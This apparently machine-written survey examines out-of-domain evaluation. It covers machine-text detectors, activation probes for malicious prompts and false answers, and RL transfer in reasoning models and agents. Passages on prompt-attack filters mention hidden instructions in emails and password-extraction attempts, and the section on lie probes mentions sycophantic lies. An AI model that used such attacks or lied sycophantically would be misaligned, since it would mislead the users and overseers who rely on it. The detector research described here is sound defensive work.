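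A search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the selected examples on models that were not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the comments that models most often got wrong showed almost none. Some of the effect could still come from wrong labels, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often.

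*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that out-of-distribution accuracy rises in line with in-distribution accuracy because popular benchmarks lack shifts in which shortcuts lower out-of-distribution accuracy. If that is right, a good linear fit is a reason to look for a harsher test. Where no line fits, effective robustness has no baseline, so researchers should report both accuracies instead.

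### Averaging over domains

A test with K folds gives K scores, and how researchers combine them can change the result by several points. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with invented data, in which a model gets 9 of 10 cases right in one fold and 72 of 90 in another.

| Summary | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold with 10 cases | 90.0% | 66.7% |
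| Fold with 90 cases | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Mean over folds | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| All cases together | 81.0% | 79.6% |

The mean over domains estimates how well a model does in a typical new domain. The example-weighted mean, which pools all examples, estimates how well it does on a random example from this collection. The mean over domains is usually better for claims about unseen domains, since the largest dataset is often just the one that was easiest to collect. However, a very small domain can make this mean much noisier.

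Neither average shows the accuracy on the worst domain. In another of Baygin and colleagues' invented examples, a medical classifier has 93.0% accuracy when data from three centres are mixed. With each centre held out in turn, its accuracy is 89%, 80% and 61%. The mean is 76.7%, but a hospital would want to know about the 61%.

Accuracy on the worst domain is a sensible headline figure when failure in any domain would be serious. But it tends to fall as a benchmark includes more domains, even if the model is equally accurate on all of them. With 20 domains of 100 examples each and a true accuracy of 80% on each domain, the lowest observed score will be about 72% or 73% by chance. Worst-domain scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of domains.

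### Why pooled AUROC misleads

AUROC raises a further problem because it compares examples with one another. Researchers can calculate it separately for each held-out domain or once on the pooled scores. But in a leave-one-domain-out test, the pooled scores come from K different models, whose scales may not match.

Suppose two abusive and two harmless posts come from each of two forums, and each forum's posts are scored by the model that didn't train on that forum.

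| Held-out forum | Scores of abusive posts | Scores of harmless posts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| Cooking | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Both, pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

Each model ranks the posts in its own forum perfectly. The pooled figure is lower because four of the 16 pairs compare an abusive cooking post with a harmless gaming post, and the gaming model gives higher scores to everything.

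Pooling can also make a useless model look perfect. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that ignores its input and outputs 1/p − 1/n, where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative training examples. Leaving out a positive example lowers p and so raises the output. If each example is held out in turn, every positive therefore gets a higher score than every negative, and the pooled AUROC is 1.

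The usual bias is in the other direction. Classifiers tend to give higher scores when more of their training examples are positive. Holding out a forum full of abuse leaves less abuse in the training data, so the model gives lower scores to the forum with the most positives. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026), a study of eye movements, reports that this bias is worst when the folds differ in their mix of classes. Collections of prompt attacks are an extreme case because many contain only one class.

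Mozaffari and Nadi avoid the problem by comparing only positives and negatives from the same fold. With P_i positives and N_i negatives in domain i,

AUROC_i = (correctly ordered pairs in domain i) / (P_i · N_i),

within-fold AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs in all domains) / Σ P_i · N_i.

Ties count as half a correct pair. Large domains dominate this version because a domain with 500 examples of each class has 100 times as many pairs as one with 50 of each. A plain mean of the AUROC_i gives every domain equal weight.

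AUROC is undefined on a domain with only one class, because P_i · N_i is then zero. For such a domain, the researcher can report the share of attacks caught, or the share of harmless prompts flagged, at a threshold set on the training domains.

Pooling scores across domains is valid when they all come from the same model. The pooled AUROC then reflects whether one threshold could work in every domain, which matters for deployment.

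### How certain is the result?

A benchmark with 100,000 examples from four domains contains a lot of evidence about those four domains and very little about a fifth. If true accuracy varies between domains with standard deviation τ, and each of K domains has n test examples, the standard error of the mean over domains is roughly

√(τ²/K + p(1 − p)/(K · n)),

where p is the average accuracy. For p = 80% and τ = 10 points:

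| Domains | Examples per domain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 2,000 | 5.0 points |
| 16 | 200 | 2.6 points |

Testing on four times as many domains halves the standard error of the measured accuracy loss, though the reduction is smaller if the domains resemble one another. Even ten times as many examples per domain barely reduce it. When the spread across datasets is as wide as in *Latent Undertow*, 25 to 30 points, even 29 held-out datasets leave a standard error of about 5 points.

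Researchers often use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. For a claim about new domains, they should resample whole domains rather than individual results, because a model's answers within a domain tend to be right or wrong together.

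In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned a small language model twice on each of 18 datasets. Rane then tested whether a classifier could predict from statistics of the changed weights which of five subject areas the training data came from, holding out each dataset in turn. Rane later added a third run per dataset, trained on a freshly drawn sample.

| Fine-tuned models | Accuracy | Interval from drawing single models | Interval from drawing whole datasets |
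|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 41.7% | 25.0% to 58.3% | 19.4% to 63.9% |
| 54 | 40.7% | 27.8% to 53.7% | 20.3% to 61.1% |

Drawing single models makes the original result look clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing, but drawing whole datasets does not, so Rane doesn't treat the result as established. The third run narrowed the interval from drawing single models by about 7 points. It narrowed the interval from drawing whole datasets by only about 4 points because it added no new datasets.

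The right unit to sample depends on the claim. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a leave-one-dataset-out study of facial movements, samples people within five datasets. This can show whether a loss on one of these datasets is larger than chance variation between people, but not how large the loss would be on a sixth dataset.

With very few domains, no method gives a useful confidence interval. For Baygin and colleagues' three centres, the formula based on Student's t distribution gives a 95% interval from 41% to 112%. Resampling whole centres gives 61% to 89%, which are the lowest and highest observed scores. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, standard deviation and range in such cases.

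Folds also share training data, so their scores are not independent. With 17 datasets, any two folds have 15 of their 16 training datasets in common, and one badly labelled dataset can lower the scores in every fold that trains on it. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for this because it resamples the existing scores without retraining. Mozaffari and Nadi instead retrained their classifiers on every new sample of participants. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time, so the intervals were wider than necessary. Retraining is feasible for probes but rarely for a fine-tuned language model.

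Comparing two methods on the same domains is easier, because the difficulty of each domain affects both. The researcher calculates the difference between the methods in each domain, then resamples whole domains. Winning in all four domains of a benchmark is still weak evidence that a method is better. If the methods were equally good and the folds independent, one or the other would win all four an eighth of the time. A benchmark needs at least six domains for the chance of such a sweep to fall below 5%.

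## How much do text classifiers lose on an unseen domain?

On an unseen domain, text classifiers lose anywhere from almost nothing to their entire advantage over guessing. The loss depends heavily on how varied the training data are and which measure researchers report. The most detailed evidence concerns detectors of machine-written text, filters for malicious prompts, and probes for false answers.

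### Detectors of machine-written text

In the leave-one-domain-out test on MAGE, the RoBERTa detectors of Shen and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.982 for a detector trained on all ten domains. The gap was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where they detected 58.8% of machine-written texts on average, compared with 80.1% for the detector trained on all ten.

In the table, the last two columns are for detectors that also used a few labelled texts from the held-out domain.

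| Held-out domain | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Adapted detector | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit arguments | 0.987 | 86.6% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Scientific writing | 0.953 | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.975 | 69.2% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| Reddit explanations | 0.957 | 66.2% | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| TLDR news | 0.933 | 62.6% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| Everyday scenarios | 0.930 | 60.2% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
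| Creative stories | 0.971 | 55.2% | 73.8% | 83.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 50.8% | 54.8% | 62.4% |
| Five-sentence stories | 0.865 | 37.4% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| BBC news | 0.825 | 27.4% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Mean | 0.934 | 58.8% | 62.5% | 69.0% |

AUROC does not reliably predict the detection rate. Creative stories have the third-highest AUROC but the seventh-highest detection rate. The test has about 500 human texts per domain, so a false-positive rate of 1% allows about five false alarms, and the detection rate depends on the few human texts that look most machine-like.

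The detection rates have a standard deviation of 17 points. If the ten domains were a random sample of all domains, a rough 95% interval for the average detection rate would run from 47% to 71%. For any single new domain, it would run from 18% to 99%, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

All these rates depend on resetting the threshold for each new domain. With a fixed threshold of 0.95, the false-positive rate was 60.4%, because the detectors were often wrong and almost always confident. Of the 10,000 test texts, 99.4% received a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, and 69% of these confident predictions were right. Roughly 3,080 were wrong, and 3,019 of those were human texts misclassified as machine-written. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a new domain as causing either missed machine text or more false alarms, and the confident errors here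 were almost all false alarms.

### Do a few labelled examples help?

Shen and colleagues also built a detector designed to adapt quickly. In training, they repeatedly took ten human-written and ten machine-written texts from one source domain, made three small updates to the detector, and then adjusted its starting point so that such updates would work better on other texts from that domain. Before each test, they made three updates in the same way, using ten texts of each kind from the held-out domain.

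This raised the average detection rate by 3.7 points but lowered it in three of the ten domains. The standard error of the gain across domains is 3.3 points, so it could easily be chance. They then combined the two detectors:

combined score = w · p_original + (1 − w) · p_adapted, where w = 2 · |p_original − 0.5|.

The original detector therefore gets more weight when its probability is far from 0.5. The combination scored 10 points higher than the original, with a standard error of 2.7. It raised AUROC in all ten domains, although the detection rate on Reddit explanations fell slightly. Shen and colleagues chose this formula because it did best on the same held-out domains, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

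The number of labelled texts seems to matter little. On HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, the adapted detector caught 87.3% of machine-written texts with either five or fifty examples per class. Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adaptation comes mainly from the starting point. On HC3, however, adaptation brought no benefit, since the original detector caught 89.6%.

### Moving to another benchmark

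The losses are usually larger when the whole benchmark changes. Shen and colleagues trained one detector on each of four benchmarks and tested it on the other three. Across the twelve pairs, AUROC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.99 on the detectors' own benchmarks, and the detection rate at 1% false positives averaged 31%, compared with 88%. In the most extreme case, a detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on the academic texts in FAID but a detection rate of only 4.2%. FAID also includes texts that a person and a model wrote together, so part of the loss may come from differences in how the benchmarks define machine-written text.

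HC3 is an exception. The detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6% of the machine-written text in HC3 and 80.1% in MAGE itself, so its source drop was negative. HC3 is probably easier, since all its machine text comes from ChatGPT and one of its five domains is Reddit explanations, which MAGE also contains.

Adding more benchmarks to the training data didn't reliably help. The best detector trained on three pooled benchmarks reached an AUROC of 0.828 on FAID, while the one trained on MIRAGE alone reached 0.920. On MAGE, the pooled detector scored 0.610, below the 0.725 of a detector OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text. Shen and colleagues attribute this to MAGE containing text from models of that period, which suggests that the model that wrote a text can matter as much as its topic.

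Results for similar detectors also differ greatly between studies. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that RoBERTa and another trained detector averaged an AUROC of about 0.42 on unseen topics, worse than guessing, and suggests that they had overfitted to the vocabulary of the training domain. The RoBERTa detectors in the MAGE test did much better, perhaps partly because overfitting in this way would be harder with nine training domains. The method *WaveDetect* proposes, which ignores vocabulary and looks for rhythms in how predictable each successive word is, averaged 0.956.

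Which domains are hard also depends on the detector. In *WaveDetect*, zero-shot detectors, which need no labelled training texts, lost a lot of accuracy on legal text. But *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on Chinese text, suggests that the restricted vocabulary of legal writing may make machine text easier to recognise. It also reports that zero-shot detectors tend to do poorly on the same domains, whereas each trained detector has its own weaknesses, so testing one trained detector is a poor way to predict where another will fail.

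### Filters for malicious prompts

Fomin repeated the comparison of random splits and held-out datasets with probes on four language models. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Language model | Random splits | Datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the smallest model's printed scores give a gap of 16.9. The four probes look equally good on random splits, so a developer who ran only this usual test would have no reason to avoid the Qwen models. A probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.910 with datasets held out, no better than the probe on the 8B model.

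A more flexible classifier didn't help either. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.841 with datasets held out, compared with 0.912 for plain logistic regression. All the held-out figures pool scores from 17 separately trained probes, which can distort AUROC. Within the six datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

A probe trained on datasets that each contain only one label can learn a misleading shortcut. For example, if the office emails in its training data are all harmless, it may classify emails in a new dataset as harmless even when attackers have hidden instructions in them. Such shortcuts explain only part of the loss, because accuracy also falls by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels. Adding a sixth dataset with both labels, which has 15,000 prompts, 95% of them malicious, increases the fall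 to 41.1 points, so a single large, lopsided dataset can dominate the average.

### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

The 96.6% accuracy of Fomin's dataset classifier (guessing would achieve 5.6%) shows that the activations contain information about the source, but not that the malicious-prompt probes use it. To investigate that, Fomin trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is missing, its coefficient retention is

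r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2. If its lowest weight with any one dataset left out is 1.8, its retention is 0.9. If leaving out one particular dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, its retention is 0.03.

Fomin counts features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% at 0.3, 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look like good features.

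But a feature that correctly recognises an attack can also have low retention. If only one dataset covers that kind of attack, the feature will lose its weight when the dataset is left out. Six of the 14 shortcuts depend on a dataset of password-extraction attempts that supplies nearly all the benchmark's examples of that attack.

Removing all 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin thinks other features carry the same information, and doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. It is also possible that many of these shortcuts did little harm.

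The seven remedies that Fomin tried had small effects on accuracy with datasets held out:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to recognise the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
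| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

For comparison, on the six datasets with official test sets, holding the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points. None of the remedies recovered nearly that much, though Fomin did not tune every one exhaustively and the first was unstable across runs.

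The second remedy is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset evidently also help to identify attacks. That is to be expected when so many datasets have only one label. If every email in the training data is harmless, no reweighting can separate the features of harmless prompts from the features of emails. Collecting malicious and harmless prompts from the same sources looks more promising, but Fomin didn't test it.

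### Probes for false answers

Researchers also train probes to detect a language model's false answers from its activations. The published results for these probes seem to conflict.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested hallucination detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which language models answer questions about documents, summarise texts, or turn structured data into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the data task, compared with 52% on questions and 46% on summaries. They therefore tried flagging every answer on the data task and nothing else, which gave an AUROC of 0.71. The leading detector, ReDeEP, reached 0.73 on the whole dataset, but only 0.40 on the data task, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. The data task is easy to recognise because its prompts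 contain JSON, and a simple probe identified it perfectly from the activations.

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the five methods had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Logistic regression fell from an overall AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. But it had little detection ability to lose, because its AUROC within the separate RAGTruth tasks was only 0.64 to 0.69, and much of its overall score came from telling the tasks apart.

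Other researchers have found smaller losses, even with the same detector, SAPLMA. This is a small neural network that takes a language model's activations as input. At least four studies have tested it on new data: one by Dubanowska and colleagues, one by Deng and colleagues, *TriLens* (2026), and *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The last study uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers.

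| Study | Training data | Test data | Measure | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth | SQuAD | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Deng and colleagues | One of six datasets | The other five | AUROC | – | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| *TriLens* | One of four datasets | Each of the others | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mi and colleagues | Three of four datasets | The fourth | Macro-F1 | 73.9 | 65.8 |

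Only Mi and colleagues ran a true leave-one-dataset-out test. SAPLMA lost 3 points on one dataset and 14 on another. A different detector, based on the language model's attention, scored higher on the trivia dataset when trained on the other three datasets (74.1) than when trained on the trivia questions themselves (71.7), so its target drop was negative.

Detectors that measure uncertainty seem to transfer better than those that use raw activations. The method in *TriLens* measures how uncertain the language model is about the next word at each layer. Its AUROC was 0.907 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.848 on others. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, several methods that need no training outperformed SAPLMA on new datasets, with AUROCs of up to 0.70.

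Deng and colleagues did better still by continuing the conversation. They ask the language model follow-up questions until it has given 20 answers, and use SAPLMA to give each answer k a score S_k. They then look for the sharpest spike:

SpikeScore = the largest value of |S_(k+1) − 2S_k + S_(k−1)|.

A model that started with a false answer is more likely to contradict itself later, which makes the scores jump. This raised the average AUROC on new datasets to between 0.75 and 0.79, depending on the model, but required generating 19 extra answers.

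### Is there a general direction for truth?

A linear probe scores an answer as θ · h + b, where h is the vector of activations and θ is the direction along which the probe separates true answers from false ones. If all domains shared the same direction, a probe trained on any one of them should work on the others.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The probes transferred between similar trivia tasks but mostly failed elsewhere. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. "Orthogonal" may be too strong a word, because the activations had 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.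 A cosine of 0.4 would still indicate that the two directions have a good deal in common.

Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh also led to large losses, and a more complex probe made of 16 small networks did no better. Azizian and colleagues then tried to make the probes safe for new tasks by calibrating their thresholds so that they would accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct. With ordinary thresholds, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but 69% or more in a fifth of the tests. The most cautious calibration lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers the probes recognised from 52% to 24%.

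*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

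The probes also did badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user asked for. A probe that detects factual truth will tend to get these labels backwards. This is a concept shift, so part of the failure comes from how the dataset defines a lie. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, which would be 0.72 with the labels reversed.

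When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general direction for truth exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it.

These findings are compatible. Suppose true and false answers to history questions differ along a direction u, and answers to arithmetic questions differ along a perpendicular direction v. A probe trained on history uses u and is at chance on arithmetic. A probe trained on both can use u + v, which gives the score

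(u + v) · h = u · h + v · h.

The first term separates true from false on history questions and adds only noise on arithmetic questions, while the second does the reverse. So a probe trained on either domain can fail on the other, and the two probes can be perpendicular, even when a single direction works in both domains. That direction would not help with legal questions if true and false were separated along a third direction there.

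The results of Azizian and colleagues are consistent with this. When they added up the seven separate probes, the sum did about as well as a probe trained on all seven tasks, and both were only slightly worse than each task's own probe. Ying and colleagues also think their general direction may be a mixture of specific ones. Shifting a smaller Llama model's activations along most of the domain-specific directions made it favour correct answers slightly more, while shifting them along the general direction made it favour correct answers less. But their five kinds of statement must have something in common, because the probes transferred from one to another.

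The studies also test somewhat different abilities. Most of the statements in the five-way test are short and simple, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and another language model wrote them. The probes of Azizian and colleagues had to detect the model's own mistakes. A model may represent an obvious falsehood as false without representing its own wrong answer to a hard question as wrong. Training data vary widely even among published lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes and finds that they differ most in the composition of their training data.

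Ying and colleagues can predict almost exactly which probes will transfer. For probes with directions w_A and w_B, they calculate

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · (w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This accounts for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect in its own domain, a probe that agrees with it there has to be good too. The formula also requires a probe already trained on the target domain, so it can't predict performance in a domain without labels.

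Further training of the language model can also change the result. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 after its training as a chatbot. Developers who update a model should therefore repeat the held-out test.

Ying and colleagues' all-domain probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success is little evidence that it would work on new ones. The probes tested on a held-out dataset were trained on only three or six others. Ying and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well, which suggests that three or six may be too few. Adding training datasets one at a time, while keeping the same ones held out, would show how many a probe needs to transfer well.

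## Do fine-tuned generative models and agents carry over to unseen domains?

A generative model fine-tuned on several domains usually also improves on a related domain left out of training, and it can perform nearly as well as a model trained on that domain. Agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment such as a web shop, improve much less outside their training environment and sometimes get worse.

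Leaving out a domain removes only its training tasks. A model fine-tuned without peer reviews keeps whatever it learned about them in pretraining, so it can already do part of the task before fine-tuning begins. If f_0 is the model at that point,

gain_i = score(f_{−i}, D_i) − score(f_0, D_i).

A negative gain means that training on the other domains made the model worse on domain i. The target drop answers a different question, namely how far the model falls short of one that did train on the domain. Together they give

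share of the improvement kept = gain_i / (gain_i + target drop_i).

Suppose a model scores 40 before fine-tuning, 55 after fine-tuning on other domains, and 60 when the training data include the test domain. The gain is 15 points and the target drop is 5, so the model keeps 75% of the 20-point improvement. Many studies report only the gain or only the drop. LENS, for example, compared its source models only with target models, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning on other people's prompts helped or hurt.

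### Comparing two documents

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B to compare two texts on the same subject. The four tasks are to copy out the passages that agree, the passages that conflict, the passages found only in the first text, and the passages found only in the second. The texts come from factual news, political news and peer reviews of research papers. Each fold trains the model on two of these domains and tests it on the third. The table averages F1 over the four tasks.

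| Held-out domain | Before fine-tuning | Domain held out | Domain included | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual news | 50.6 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 94% |
| Political news | 50.5 | 69.2 | 70.3 | 94% |
| Peer reviews | 42.3 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 76% |

Holding out either news domain lowered scores by less than 2 points on every task, while holding out peer reviews lowered them by between 4.79 and 6.67 points. The two news domains are similar, and some of the political articles come from the same collection as the factual ones, so only the peer-review fold tests a really different kind of text.

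That fold also has the least training data, because peer reviews make up 45% of the benchmark. But when Hossain and Karmaker trained on a random quarter of the data, F1 fell by only 2.2 points on agreements and 3.0 on conflicts. Holding out peer reviews lowered F1 by 6.7 and 4.8 points on the same tasks, so the smaller training set explains only part of the loss.

Some of what carries over may be a labelling style. The same language models labelled all three domains, so a model fine-tuned on any one domain can learn their conventions, such as how much of a sentence to copy. The labels are still fairly good, since human annotators agreed with 83% to 96% of them, depending on the task.

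*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) ran a similar test across ten domains, with a model trained to decline questions about an image when the image doesn't support an answer. Each fold also dropped training examples that used an image from the held-out domain, an easily missed source of leakage. On eight domains, the model did about as well as one trained on all ten. The other two, both of chest X-rays, were difficult even when the model had trained on them. Holding out a domain did, however, lead the model to decline questions it should have answered, including 59% of those in one set of pathology images.

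### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested how reinforcement learning on one kind of reasoning affects others. They used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same problem. If answer j gets reward R_j, its advantage is

A_j = (R_j − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base four times, each time on 5,000 problems from a single domain.

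| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (range over the runs) | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

Every model improved on every test, but the transfer is lopsided. Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did. In the other direction, training on mathematics raised the logic score by 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic. (These figures come from tests during training. A separate final test gave the mathematics model 82.8%, so scores from the two shouldn't be mixed.)

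Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning brings it out. But the model may simply have learned to give its answers in the required form. GPQA, the science test, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic it still scored below 25%, so those gains are poor evidence of better scientific reasoning. Training another model with rewards only for the form of its answers would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

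Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, also trained only on mathematics, but gave the model a Python interpreter. Their 7B model scored 73.6% on questions from many subjects, compared with 60.4% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Their training began from the base version, so the difference isn't strictly a gain over the starting model. They didn't train a model on the other subjects, so the target drop is unknown.

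Gains outside the training domain can be smaller than the variation between runs. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an older Qwen model trained on school mathematics improved its average on other benchmarks from 53.5% to between 53.9% and 56.6%, depending on the variant of the method. For two variants, the standard deviation over three runs was larger than the gain.

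*ROSS* (2026) reports similar results for a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, retrained on a selection of the model's own answers. Retraining on mathematics raised its scores on all the coding and instruction-following benchmarks tested, while retraining on code changed its scores on three mathematics competitions by −1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points.

### One training domain or all but one?

The reasoning experiment trains on one domain and tests on the rest. This is usually harder than a leave-one-domain-out test because training on several domains exposes shortcuts and makes it more likely that one of the training domains resembles the target.

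On the science test, the three models trained on other domains averaged 23.4%, but the one trained on puzzles reached 29.2%. A leave-one-domain-out test that held out science would always include the puzzles in the training data.

Training on more domains doesn't always help, because domains can interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on logic, and it scored 80.5% on logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. When they mixed mathematics, science and logic in one run, the logic score rose to 95.4%. The order of training also matters. Training on mathematics and then science gave 40.8% on science, while the reverse order gave 25.4%, about the level of guessing. Leave-one-domain-out results for a model trained in stages therefore need to be reported with the order of the stages.

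### Agents in a new environment

A new domain can change an agent's available actions and the form of the feedback, as well as the subject. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The environments are online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). The table gives the change in score, in points.

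| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training an agent in one environment usually improves its scores in others, but always by far less than in the environment it was trained in. On ALFWorld, the best 7B model trained in another environment scored 31.5, compared with 92.0 for the one trained on ALFWorld. Some large losses don't show in the averages. After training on BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

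Harder tasks in a familiar environment are much less of a problem. Training the 7B model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments, WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) or SciWorld (laboratory tasks), and tested it in the other three. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. Reinforcement learning in one environment then lowered the model's success rate in the others in all 12 comparisons.

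Both studies measured how training on ALFWorld affects performance on WebShop. In the study by Xi and colleagues, it raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 5.7 points, while in the study by Liu and colleagues it lowered the success rate by 7.8 points. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues started from a model they had just fine-tuned on three of the four environments, so only Sokoban was entirely new to post-training. Most of their losses therefore come from the model forgetting recently learned skills, rather than failing to handle an unseen environment.

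### Which training environments do least damage?

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that predict how well an agent trained in it does elsewhere, and settled on two. The first is how much information the agent has to process at each step, measured by the average number of characters in the description of the current state. The second is how much planning the tasks need, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, with failures counted as 50 steps. They compared the environments by rank, and the average changes in success rate, in percentage points, give the same order.

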